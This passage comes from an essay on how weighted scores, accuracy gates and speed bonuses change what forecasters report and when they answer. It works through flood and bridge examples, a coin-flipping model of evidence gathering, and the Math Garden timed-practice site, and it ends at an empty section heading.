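Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as the height of a river, rather than a yes-or-no event. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, prove the corresponding result for these. Suppose the forecaster's belief about a quantity y has density g(y), and the organizer multiplies a proper score by a nonnegative weight w(y). Her best report is then the density

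w(y)·g(y) / ∫ w(z)·g(z) dz.

To find her best report, the forecaster multiplies her belief in each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weighted score is improper unless the weight is the same for every outcome. The tilted belief is this formula applied to two outcomes.

Say a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the river will peak below four metres, a 20% chance that it will peak between four and six, and a 10% chance that it will go higher. To encourage special care over big floods, an agency multiplies her score by 1, 2 or 5 for these outcomes respectively. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.6. Dividing each product by that total gives her best report, which is about 44%, 25% and 31%. She now does best by reporting a chance of a big flood about three times as high as the one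 she believes.

The statisticians Amisano and Giacomini made this mistake in 2007 when they proposed a test that compares forecasts by multiplying the log score by a weight. According to *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, the test favours whichever forecast puts more probability where the weight is high, whatever the true distribution is.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If the weight on one outcome is zero, as it was when Ruth's forecast went unscored, the tilted belief is 1 for anyone who thinks the event is possible. Lerch and colleagues named this the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, they write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

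Their examples include the economists who became famous for having predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial that followed the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a forecaster's incentive to predict a disaster. She looks good if it comes, and nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't.

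To see how badly such judging can go, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which the quantity to be forecast was the sum of a signal and some noise, with the signal accounting for a third of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and makes the best use of it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" sees the signal too, but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the quantity. The table gives the average penalties, so lower is better:

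| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, top 5% | Log penalty, all cases | Log penalty, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best, on both measures, over the highest 5% of outcomes. This reversal depends on the noise, and when the signal was strong enough, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore most serious for events that are hard to predict, such as financial crises and earthquakes.

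An organizer who drops the uneventful cases gets the same ranking as if she had given them a weight of zero. She divides by a smaller number of cases, but Lerch and colleagues note that this rescales every competitor's average equally. They also point out that she can safely sort cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For instance, she could look at every occasion on which someone gave a flood at least a 50% chance and count how many floods occurred.

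Scoring forecasts as soon as the event happens creates the same problem for anyone who evaluates before all the events have had time to occur. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* simulates forecasts of when 10,000 products will fail. Two of the forecasters have the same information, but one uses it correctly and the other predicts failure too early. Once every product has failed, the correct forecaster has the lower average penalty, 0.495 against 0.576. If the evaluators score only the products that have failed after four months, about 21% of them, the forecaster who predicts failure too early has the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315.

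Including the surviving products isn't always enough. The survival-CRPS, a score from the medical literature, includes them, but in the same simulation, with a cut-off at two months, it still gives the better score to the forecaster who predicts failure too early. For a failed product, this score also penalizes any probability of surviving past the cut-off, at every later date, but it has no matching penalty for a product that is still working.

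The remedy is to end the scoring at the same date for every product. For each moment up to that date, the evaluators compare the forecast probability that the product has failed by then with whether it has, compute the Brier penalty, and add up the penalties. Each moment counts equally, whether or not the product has failed. With a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster again has the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275.

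## What happens when the bonus is paid only for accurate forecasts?

Organizers use accuracy gates because a speed bonus without one rewards worthless forecasts. Suppose a tournament adds 0.2 to the Brier reward for every forecast made on the first day. Someone who enters 0.5 on each question without reading it collects the 0.2 every time, on top of the 0.75 that a report of 0.5 always earns. Her reports may even be honest, since she has no idea what will happen, but the organizers learn nothing from them.

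Test designers know the problem well. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) describes rapid guessing as common both in low-stakes tests and in high-stakes tests with tight time limits. In the low-stakes tests, unmotivated people answer before they have had time to read the question, and they are right about as often as if they had picked at random. Van der Linden (2009) asks whether it would be fair to treat the time spent on a wrong answer as equivalent to the time spent on a right one. A 2026 contest for question-answering software, described in *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), paid a time bonus in its two automated rounds only for correct answers. (The final round had no time bonus.)

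In that contest an answer was either correct or not. When forecasts are probabilities, the organizer has to choose what counts as accurate, and some choices make honest reporting a losing strategy. The four gates below all sound reasonable. In each, Ruth believes the bridge has a 0.7 chance of opening in time.

### The right side of one half

In the first scheme, a fast answer earns a fixed bonus b if Ruth's report was on the right side of one half. Any report above 0.5 earns the bonus with probability 0.7, and any below 0.5 with probability 0.3. Raising her report from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change her expected bonus but lowers her expected score. The bonus is a multiple of the zero-one score, which is weakly proper, so by the general test for bonuses her best report stays at 0.7 however large b is.

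The organizer still needs a rule for reports of exactly 0.5. If they count as right whatever happens, Ruth can guarantee herself the bonus by reporting 0.5. This raises her expected bonus by 0.3b and lowers her expected Brier reward by 0.04, so lying benefits her once b is above about 0.133. If they count as wrong whatever happens, someone who believes 0.5 never earns the bonus by saying so, but has an even chance of it if she reports a slightly different number, such as 0.501, so any bonus is large enough to make her lie. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-one score that avoids both problems by treating 0.5 as half right. Announcing in advance that 0.5 counts as "yes" also works.

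With more than two options, the safe version pays the bonus if the option the forecaster rated most likely happens. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) gives a reason for a similar rule even when forecasts are not timed. Suppose the second of three options turns out to be true. One forecast gave the options probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and another gave 0.51, 0.49 and 0. The first had the right favourite, but its Brier penalty, summed over the options, is 0.653, compared with 0.520 for the second. The paper's rule therefore adds a fixed penalty whenever the favourite is wrong, which has the same effect on the best report as a fixed bonus whenever it is right.

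*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) corrects the original proof that this penalty preserves truthful reporting. An honest forecaster incurs the penalty whenever her favourite doesn't happen, but the original proof assumed she never does. In the corrected proof, a forecaster's chance of avoiding the penalty is the probability of the option she names as favourite, so she can't do better than name the one she thinks most likely. Adding the penalty to a strictly proper score therefore leaves it strictly proper, however large the penalty is.

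Ahmadian recommends breaking ties by a fixed order of the options. If all tied options count as right, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 does better by reporting one third for each once the penalty exceeds about 0.093.

If an organizer adds a third option but keeps the words "more than half", the gate changes and is no longer safe. A forecaster who believes 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 can't earn the bonus honestly, because none of her probabilities is above one half. If she raises the first to just over 0.5 and lowers the other two equally, her expected Brier penalty, summed over the options, rises by about 0.004. She also gains a 45% chance of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.01 is enough to tempt her.

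### A minimum probability for what happened

Perhaps the organizer thinks that 0.51 is too timid to deserve a bonus. In the second scheme she pays b only if the forecaster gave at least 0.8 to what happened. Ruth's honest 0.7 now earns no bonus whether or not the bridge opens. If she reports 0.8, she loses (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 of her expected Brier reward and gains a 70% chance of b. The exaggeration pays when

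0.7b > 0.01,

which means any bonus above about 0.014. Under the log reward, the same move costs 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028, and the bonus has to exceed about 0.040. She never goes beyond 0.8, since a higher report costs more and earns no extra bonus.

Under the Brier reward, a forecaster with a belief p between one half and 0.8 reports 0.8 if (0.8 − p)² is less than bp. With a bonus of 0.1, that holds for every belief from about 0.56 up to 0.8. Similarly, beliefs from 0.2 to about 0.44 all become reports of 0.2. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 47% of reports would be exactly 0.2 or 0.8. Once the bonus exceeds 0.18, no forecaster with a belief between 0.2 and 0.8 reports that belief. With log scores and a bonus of 0.1, the range of beliefs reported as 0.8 is a little narrower, starting at about 0.65.

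Even a buyer who knows every detail of the scheme can't work out what a forecaster believes from the report, because a report of 0.8 could come from someone who believes 0.57 or someone who believes 0.8.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a similar gate and show how it can be useful. In their model, an agent reports the probability that its action will succeed and receives a proper score. If the report is high enough, the agent also gets permission to act, which it values. Suppose that permission is worth 0.09 in units of the Brier reward and that the principal wants to approve every agent whose true belief is at least 0.4. She should set the bar at 0.7, because reporting 0.7 instead of 0.4 lowers the expected reward of an agent who believes 0.4 by exactly 0.3² = 0.09. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 then report 0.7, those below 0.4 report truthfully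 and don't get permission, and the principal approves exactly the agents she wanted to. She doesn't need to know how common the different beliefs are. However, she only learns which of two groups each agent belongs to, so the scheme doesn't suit anyone who wants the probabilities themselves.

The bar can also be another forecaster's report. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describes a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters each care about their proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Suppose Ruth expects her rival to report 0.75. Her honest report of 0.7 wins the bonus only if the bridge doesn't open, which she thinks has a 30% chance. Reporting 0.76 wins if it does open, so her chance of the bonus rises to 70%. The change lowers her expected Brier reward by 0.0036, so she benefits from it if the bonus is above 0.009.

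### A bonus in proportion to accuracy

A sliding scale looks like a gentler alternative to a bar. The third scheme pays λ times the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so that a report of 0.7 earns 0.7λ if the bridge opens and 0.3λ if it doesn't. This is the improper linear reward again, now used as a gate. The expected bonus for a belief p has slope λ(2p − 1), and under the Brier reward the best report solves

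2(p − q) + λ(2p − 1) = 0, so q = p + λ(p − ½).

Each forecaster's report is further from one half than her belief, by a fraction λ of the belief's distance from one half. With λ = 0.2, Ruth, who believes 0.7, reports 0.74. Anyone who believes about 0.92 or more reports 1, because the formula gives a value of at least 1. Under the log reward, the report q solves p − q + λ(2p − 1)q(1 − q) = 0, where p is the belief. Ruth then reports about 0.716, and nobody who is less than certain reports 1.

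A buyer who knows λ can undo the stretch for reports below 1 by computing (q + λ/2)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.2, this turns 0.74 back into 0.7. Like any correction of this kind, it distorts the reports of people who ignored the incentive and told the truth.

The same problem arises when the forecast is of a date. The forecaster spreads her probability over many possible days, and the natural sliding scale pays her in proportion to the density she gave the day the event happens. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* gives this reward as an example of an improper rule and notes that it leads forecasters to put too much probability on the dates they already think most likely.

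### A multiplier for answers on the right side

The fourth scheme multiplies the Brier reward by 1.5 if the report was on the right side of one half. It uses the same gate as the first scheme, which was harmless, but now the gate controls a multiplier. As long as Ruth reports more than one half, the factor is 1.5 if the bridge opens and 1 if it doesn't. Those are unequal outcome weights, so her best report is the tilted belief:

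0.7 × 1.5 / (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

Reporting less than one half would earn her much less, so 0.78 is her best report overall.

The additive version pays the same bonus for a report of 0.7 as for 0.78. Here the bonus is half of the Brier reward, and it grows with her reported confidence. If the bridge opens, the bonus is 0.455 for a report of 0.7 and 0.48 for a report of 0.8. If the bridge doesn't open, she gets no bonus with either report, so reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 doesn't reduce it.

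Nobody reports a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who believes 0.5 does equally well by reporting either number.

A speed bonus that reduces a penalty can shift reports in the opposite direction. Suppose a fast forecaster whose report is on the right side of one half has a third of her Brier penalty cancelled. The weight is now 2/3 if the bridge opens and 1 if it doesn't, so Ruth's best report falls to about 0.61. Someone who believes 0.55 does best by reporting just above one half. With the log reward, which is never above zero, multiplying by 1.5 increases the penalty for a right answer, although Ruth's best report is still 0.78.

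The table collects Ruth's best reports. The last column is the amount by which her best report beats honesty under the Brier reward.

| Gate | Best report, Brier | Best report, log | Gain from misreporting, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 added if on the right side of one half | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 added if at least 0.8 went to what happened | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 times the probability given to what happened | 0.74 | 0.716 | 0.0016 |
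| Score multiplied by 1.5 if on the right side of one half | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.008 |

People may not bother to exaggerate for a gain of 0.0016. The second scheme is more worrying, because 0.06 is a large reward for a lie that anyone can work out from the published rules.

### Faster forecasters exaggerate more

A speed term is larger for people who answer sooner, so they have more reason to misreport. Suppose that a question is open for 30 days, and that the speed term in each of the last three schemes shrinks steadily to nothing by the closing date, passing through the size in the table above on day 10. Under the Brier reward, the effects are:

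| Day of report | Lowest belief above one half reported as 0.8 (minimum of 0.8) | Ruth's report, sliding scale | Ruth's report, gated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Ruth's belief is 0.7 in every row. A buyer who received the four sliding-scale reports from four different people would conclude that they disagreed and that the early forecasters were more confident. She could even rank two people in the wrong order, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 and answers on the first day reports 0.76, while one who believes 0.75 and answers on the last day reports 0.75. When she later checked the reports against the outcomes, the fast forecasters would look overconfident, and she might blame haste even though her payments had caused the exaggeration.

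When a small speed term varies smoothly with the report, the report shifts in proportion to the term, as with the small bonuses considered earlier. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the expected score the forecaster gives up grows with the square of the speed term. If the sliding scale pays twice as much, Ruth's report moves twice as far and she gives up four times as much expected score. With a bar, the report changes abruptly instead. Under the second scheme, Ruth's report stays at 0.8 until the bonus drops below about 0.014, shortly after day 27, and then jumps back to 0.7.

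The sorting trick also stops working when the bonus changes over time. A bar of 0.8 separates people at a belief of 0.52 on the first day but at 0.62 on day 20. To keep the dividing line at 0.7, the organizer would have to lower the bar as the bonus shrank, from about 0.96 for a bonus of 0.1 to about 0.89 for a bonus of 0.05.

The distortion is also hard to measure from outcomes. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about four times as many as detecting one of 0.04. A buyer who wants to correct for speed is better off computing the shift from the published payments and the time stamp on each report. Bunching is easier to spot, since honest reporting would rarely put many forecasts at exactly 0.8, but spotting it doesn't help her recover the forecasters' beliefs.

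The first scheme, which pays a fixed bonus when the forecast is on the right side of one half, doesn't have these problems. It preserves truthful reporting whatever the size of the bonus, so the bonus can shrink over time without making early and late reports hard to compare.

### Gates that pay nothing for a quick guess

Even the safe gate only partly does what the organizer wanted. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, someone who enters 0.51 on every yes-or-no question without reading it will be right about half the time and collect half the available bonus.

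Gating may not stop slower people from guessing either. In *REFORM*, Kanaparthy, Damle and Gujar (2021) warn that when crowdsourcing workers' rewards for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague are multiplied by a factor that shrinks with time, slower workers may be encouraged to answer at random. The same can happen with forecasts. Suppose the bonus is 0.4 for being on the right side of one half, and a forecaster could reach a belief of 0.9 by working until the bonus had gone. The work would earn her 0.91 on average, while an immediate guess would earn 0.75 plus half of the bonus, or 0.95.

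The remedy is to deduct points for fast wrong answers as well as award them for fast right ones. If the speed term is +0.2 on the right side and −0.2 on the wrong side, the gap between right and wrong is still 0.4 and the honest report is still optimal. But an immediate guess now earns only 0.75 on average, so the work is worth doing. Maris and van der Maas (2012), in *Speed-accuracy response models*, analyze a similar scoring rule for timed tests, in which a right answer gains the time remaining and a wrong answer loses it. With more options, the deduction can be smaller. With four, the speed term for a guess averages zero if a wrong favourite loses a third of what a right one earns.

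An organizer who can't take points away can give everyone who answers, early or late, a fixed sum that covers the largest possible deduction. A guesser also gets this sum, but nothing extra for speed.

The same repair works for the bar at 0.8. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the condition for a bar at any probability θ: the penalty for wrongly going above it must be θ/(1 − θ) times the penalty for wrongly staying below it. For a bar of 0.8, the ratio is four to one. So a fast report of 0.8 or more could earn 0.05 if the event happens and lose 0.2 if it doesn't. A fast report of 0.2 or less would earn 0.05 if the event doesn't happen and lose 0.2 if it does, and reports in between, such as 0.5, would earn no speed bonus. Going above the bar is then worth 0.25p − 0.2 on average to a forecaster who believes p, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Ruth would lose 0.025 on average by claiming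 0.8, so she stays at 0.7.

The bonus rules so far treat one half as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, which is wrong for rare events. If floods follow 5% of storms, someone who always answers "no" in the first minute is on the right side of one half 95% of the time but has told the agency nothing. The bar should then be at 0.05. A fast forecaster who reports a probability above it could gain 0.095 if there is a flood and lose 0.005 if there isn't, with the gains and losses reversed for a report below it. Someone who knows only the base rate would then expect a bonus of zero from a report on either side of the bar, while someone with good reason to believe the probability is 0.3 would expect to gain 0.025 by reporting it honestly.

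These payments ignore how far above or below the bar the report is, so only the underlying score rewards precision. The organizer can instead combine bars at many probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a result by Schervish that practically every proper rule for a yes-or-no question is a weighted mixture of such bars, and that weighting them all equally gives the Brier score. This suggests a speed term without an explicit bar, in which a positive time factor multiplies the forecaster's Brier reward minus the Brier reward for reporting the base rate. An honest forecaster with belief p and base rate θ expects to receive the time factor times (p − θ)². That amount is zero if her belief equals the base rate and positive otherwise, and her best report is p at any speed.

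## How does a speed bonus change when people answer and how good the answer is?

Even when a speed bonus leaves Ruth's report honest, it can make her forecast worse, as it did when it gave her a reason not to wait for the inspection. In general, she does best to answer once the expected gain in score from more evidence is smaller than the bonus she would lose by waiting. Under the Brier reward, that gain is the average squared change in her belief, so if waiting lowers the bonus by 0.01, she does better to skip any evidence that would typically move her belief by less than 0.1.

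The evidence might be an engineers' report, another hour of computing or other people's published forecasts. A penalty for each word of a language model's reasoning creates the same trade-off.

### Flipping a biased coin

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, use a simple model to study when a forecaster stops gathering evidence. She must give the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. She knows only that the coin's bias, its long-run share of heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. After seeing k heads in n flips, she believes the probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is one half before any flips and two thirds after one flip that lands heads.

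The cost of a flip can just as well be a lost bonus. Suppose flips are free, but each one lowers an additive bonus by s. Suppose also that the forecaster fixes the number of flips in advance. (In the paper she decides after each flip, and the fixed version is on its list of open questions, but for the Brier reward the arithmetic is short.)

If she knew the bias x exactly, her expected Brier penalty would be x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 when every bias is equally likely. Her belief will also miss the true bias by some amount, and the average squared miss after n flips is 1/(6(n + 2)). Her expected penalty is therefore

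1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2)).

This is 1/4 before the first flip and approaches 1/6 as she keeps flipping. One more flip lowers it by

1/[6(n + 2)(n + 3)],

so she flips again as long as this is more than s.

| Bonus lost per flip | Flips | Expected Brier reward | Typical error about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 39 | 0.829 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.821 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.806 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.24 |
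| 0.03 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.29 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared miss. She reports exactly what she believes in every row, including the last, where she reports 0.5 for every coin.

Only the slope of the bonus affects the number of flips here. A bonus that falls by 0.001 per flip leads to the same 11 flips whether it starts at 5 or 0.2, although starting at 5 costs the buyer much more and may attract more forecasters.

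A larger reward for accuracy also leads the forecaster to flip more. If the buyer pays ten times the Brier reward and leaves the bonus alone, a forecaster who loses 0.005 per flip makes 16 flips instead of 4. The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the score's size, so paying four times as much for accuracy about doubles the flips. If the buyer raises the score and the bonus by the same factor, the number of flips stays the same, unless flipping also takes effort. In that case the forecaster flips more, because the effort is smaller relative to the payments.

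### What a day is worth

The buyer may prefer a rough forecast today to a better-informed one later. To get the right balance between speed and accuracy, she has to express the value of time in units of the score.

Suppose a flood agency estimates that raising the expected Brier reward by 0.01 is worth $500 to it, and that each day of delay costs it $100. An increase of 0.002 in the expected Brier reward therefore offsets one day of delay. If the agency pays forecasters $1,000 times the Brier reward, the bonus should fall by $2 a day. A forecaster will wait for another day's evidence exactly when the agency would want her to. If each day allows one flip of the coin, she waits seven days.

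The agency pays forecasters only a fiftieth of what accuracy is worth to it, so it should also charge them only a fiftieth of what delay costs. A day's delay costs the agency $100, so the bonus should fall by $2 a day. If the bonus fell by the full $100 a day, nobody would make even the first flip. That flip raises the expected Brier reward by about 0.028, which is worth $28 to the forecaster and almost $1,400 to the agency.

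The forecaster's own effort complicates this. Suppose a day of research costs her $5. Each day then costs her and the agency $105 together, equivalent to 0.0021 of Brier reward, so research is worth continuing while it gains more than that per day. But if the agency pays her $1,000 per unit of score, she needs a daily gain of 0.005 to cover her $5. She will stop too early even without a speed bonus, and the bonus would have to rise by $2.90 a day to correct this. I doubt many agencies would want to offer that, since it also pays people who wait without doing research. Paying more for the score is more sensible, and above about $2,400 per unit, the correct bonus falls over time again.

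The bonus should also match how the value of a forecast changes over time. If a forecast is equally useful to the agency at any time before Friday and useless afterwards, the bonus should stay constant until Friday and then drop to zero. A bonus that falls steadily all week makes people answer on Tuesday, which doesn't benefit the agency.

### Which scores encourage more work?

Strictly proper rules all reward honesty, but they reward research to different degrees. Neyman and colleagues compare them in the coin model. Doubling any score encourages more flips, so they first put the rules on a common scale, on which a forecaster who always reports one half expects zero and one who knows every coin's bias averages 1. They then define an *incentivization index*,

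∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4) dx,

where G″ is the curvature of the honest forecaster's expected reward. A lower index is better. As the cost per flip, c, approaches zero, the average gap between the report and the coin's true bias approaches about 0.95 × index × c^(1/4).

When the forecaster's belief is near x after n flips, one more flip adds about x(1 − x)G″(x)/(2n²) to her expected score. She stops when this gain falls to c, the cost per flip, which happens after about √[x(1 − x)G″(x)/(2c)] flips. Her error after n flips is about √[x(1 − x)/n]. Since n is proportional to 1/√c when she stops, her error shrinks only with the fourth root of c.

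This is good news for a buyer who is unsure how steep to make a speed bonus. If she makes it twice as steep as she should, and the forecaster has no other costs, the average error rises by only about 19%. It takes a bonus 16 times too steep to double the error. (The formula assumes many flips, so it breaks down when the bonus is steep enough to stop people after one or two.)

| Rule | Index |
|---|---|
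| Best possible | 0.253 |
| hs | 0.255 |
| Log | 0.260 |
| Brier | 0.279 |
| Spherical | 0.296 |

If q is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, the hs rule gives a score of −√[(1 − q)/q] and the spherical rule gives q/√[q² + (1 − q)²]. The average error is about 7% larger with the Brier reward than with the log reward. A buyer who prefers the Brier reward can make up the difference by paying about a third more.

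The ranking depends on how much weight the buyer gives to large errors. The index above applies when she cares about the average size of the error. If she cares about the average fourth power of the error, which gives large misses much more weight, Neyman and colleagues find that the log reward is close to the best possible. For the sixteenth power, the Brier reward is nearly optimal. Their theorem covers only flips that cost very little, but their simulations suggest similar results when flips cost more.

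Flipping a coin to learn its bias resembles some real forecasting. Weather forecasters often run a simulation between 5 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. Each run takes about the same amount of computation and works roughly like a coin flip. Coin flips describe a political forecaster's work less well, since she may learn far more from her next hour of reading than from her previous one.

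### Are quick answers still calibrated?

If a forecaster is honest and updates her beliefs correctly, her reports stay *calibrated* even if she chooses when to stop, meaning that when she says 0.9, the event happens 90% of the time. For instance, she can keep flipping a coin until she gets a good run of heads without biasing her answers.

This is because she reports 0.9 only when the evidence she has seen gives the event a 90% chance. Her decision to stop depends only on that evidence, so it adds no information about the outcome. Many sequences of evidence can lead her to stop and report 0.9, but the event has a 90% chance after each one, so it also has a 90% chance over all of them together. The same argument applies separately to her reports on day 3 and on day 30, so quick and slow reports are both calibrated.

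Quick reports may still be more extreme. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster with belief q after n flips expects to gain

q(1 − q)/(n + 3)²

from one more. This is smaller when q is near 0 or 1. Suppose the bonus falls by 0.001 per flip and she decides after each flip whether to go on. If heads and tails come up about equally often, she makes 13 flips and reports something close to one half. If she sees nothing but heads, she stops after eight and reports 0.9. (The eighth flip is worth slightly less than 0.001 by itself, but she makes it because a tail would make a ninth flip worthwhile. Neyman and colleagues prove that planning ahead like this hardly changes the number of flips when they are cheap.)

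Her fastest reports are then her most confident, and the probabilities she states match how often she is right. An organizer who notices that early forecasts are more confident should compare them with the outcomes before concluding that people are rushing or exaggerating.

The pattern almost disappears under the log reward because the reward's curvature, 1/[q(1 − q)], cancels the q(1 − q) in the value of a flip. With the same bonus, the forecaster makes 20 flips if the results are mixed and 18 if they are all heads.

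Her calibration depends on her starting assumptions. If every coin is actually fair, her reports of 0.9 after eight straight heads will come true only half the time, while her reports after 13 mixed flips will be nearly right. Someone who answers early relies more on her starting assumptions, so mistakes in them do more harm to her report.

### When a multiplier rewards delay

A positive multiplier that depends only on time also keeps reports honest, but whether it makes people hurry depends on whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose Ruth expects to learn nothing new, so her belief will stay at 0.7, and the multiplier falls from 1 today to 0.5 at the end of the month.

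| Score | Expected today | Expected at the end of the month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, 1 − (q − y)² | 0.79 | 0.395 | Answer now |
| Brier penalty as a negative score, −(q − y)² | −0.21 | −0.105 | Wait |
| Log reward | −0.61 | −0.31 | Wait |

Multiplying a score by a factor that falls over time penalizes delay only if the score is positive. The log reward is negative, so the falling factor shrinks the loss and rewards delay instead. If the factor reaches zero at the closing date, everyone does best to answer at the last moment and score zero.

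The first two rows are the same Brier score with and without the constant 1. That constant never affects the best report for a given belief, but under a multiplier it affects the timing, because

m(t) × (A + S) = m(t) × S + A × m(t).

A constant A inside the bracket works as an additive speed bonus of A × m(t). The designer can use it to make people hurry, but can easily set it far too high. Within Metaculus's limits, the log reward never falls below about −6.9, so adding 7 makes every payment positive. Ruth's bridge inspection is due in a month, and its results would raise her expected log reward by about 0.15. With the 7 added, she answers without waiting for them if m(t) falls by more than about 2% over the month. Under the Brier reward, the threshold is about 7%.

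A gentler choice is to subtract a baseline score, as the earlier scheme did with the score for reporting the base rate. With one half as the baseline, this adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log reward. Ruth then waits for the inspection unless the factor falls by more than about 64%, and someone who believes 0.5 gains nothing by rushing. Individual payments can still be negative, which some organizers won't accept.

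### Timed tests

Timed tests raise the same problem in a simpler form, because the test-taker picks an option instead of stating a probability. Suppose a question has two options and a 20-second limit. One rule awards a point for each second left if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. The signed rule in *Speed-accuracy response models* awards the same points for a correct answer but deducts a point for each second left if the answer is wrong.

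Under both rules, a student at any given moment does best to choose the option she thinks more likely. They differ in how long they encourage her to think:

| Strategy | Correct answers only | Signed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 10 | 0 |
| Work for 12 seconds and be right 95% of the time | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The first rule awards more points for guessing than for working out the answer. Under the signed rule, the careful student loses only 0.4 points, while the guesser loses all 10.

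Most students face a smoother choice than this. Suppose a student's chance of being right after t seconds is 1 − ½e^(−t/4), which starts at 50% and rises quickly at first. Her best time to answer is about 3.7 seconds under the first rule, when she is right 80% of the time, and about 6 seconds under the signed rule, when she is right 89% of the time.

Both rules multiply the time remaining by a score. In the first, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so even a guesser has a positive expected score and gains by answering quickly. In the second, the score is 1 or −1, so a guess between two options has an expected score of zero. With four options, the second rule can give even a student's best option a negative expected score, which is the sign problem. A student who is 40% sure of her best option expects to lose 0.2 points for every second left, so she does best to wait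 until time runs out.

### What happened in Math Garden

The largest test of the signed rule comes from Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic. Hofman, Jansen and colleagues (2018) describe the scoring in *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*. The screen shows one virtual coin for each second available, and a coin disappears every second. A child who answers correctly wins the remaining coins, and one who makes a mistake loses that many from her total. With a limit of 20 seconds, a correct answer after 8 seconds earns 12 coins and an error after 5 seconds loses 15. Children can spend the coins on virtual prizes. They can also click a question mark to skip a problem without winning or losing coins, so a child who is unsure doesn't have to wait for the time to run out.

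To keep children motivated, Math Garden picks problems that they have about a 75% chance of solving. A correct answer to such an easy problem reveals little about a child's ability, but a fast correct answer reveals more, so the designers wanted to use answer times. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (2011) describes the first large trial, in which 3,648 children completed over 3.5 million problems in ten months, about a third of them outside school hours. The ability estimates were reliable and the children liked the site. By the end of 2017, according to Hofman and colleagues, more than 200,000 primary school children were using Math Garden and its sister sites regularly.

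A rule with such large penalties might be unfair to anxious or cautious people. *High speed high stakes scoring rule* (2014) reports on a three-year project that tested the signed rule in mathematics, statistics and chess. It found no differences in how the rule worked for people of different genders or with different levels of performance anxiety or willingness to take risks.

Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system*, report that schools and teachers complained that pupils disliked the penalty for fast mistakes. In 2019 the site replaced it with a small fixed penalty, usually a tenth of the largest possible reward. An error after 8 seconds on a 20-second problem now costs 2 coins instead of 12.

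In theory, the new rule restores the incentive to guess. With two options, an instant guess would earn 9 coins on average, while working for 12 seconds to reach a 95% chance of being correct would earn 7.5. Vermeiren and colleagues checked for this in a sample of a million responses to the addition game under each rule, from about 100,000 players in total. They found no difference between the rules in the distribution of answer times, for either correct or incorrect answers.

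This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Vermeiren and colleagues compare one period with another and don't describe any random assignment, so other changes in the site or its users could have hidden an effect. One of the researchers works for Prowise, which runs the system. A blind guess at a sum is also less likely to be right than a guess between two options, so children may have had little to gain from guessing under either rule.

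In the older data, abler children gave their wrong answers faster than other children did, a further sign that children weren't following the incentives closely. The statistical model behind the signed rule predicts that abler children take longer over wrong answers, because they think harder when they are unsure. Vermeiren and colleagues suggest that the fast mistakes were careless slips.

### People are more careful than the payments warrant

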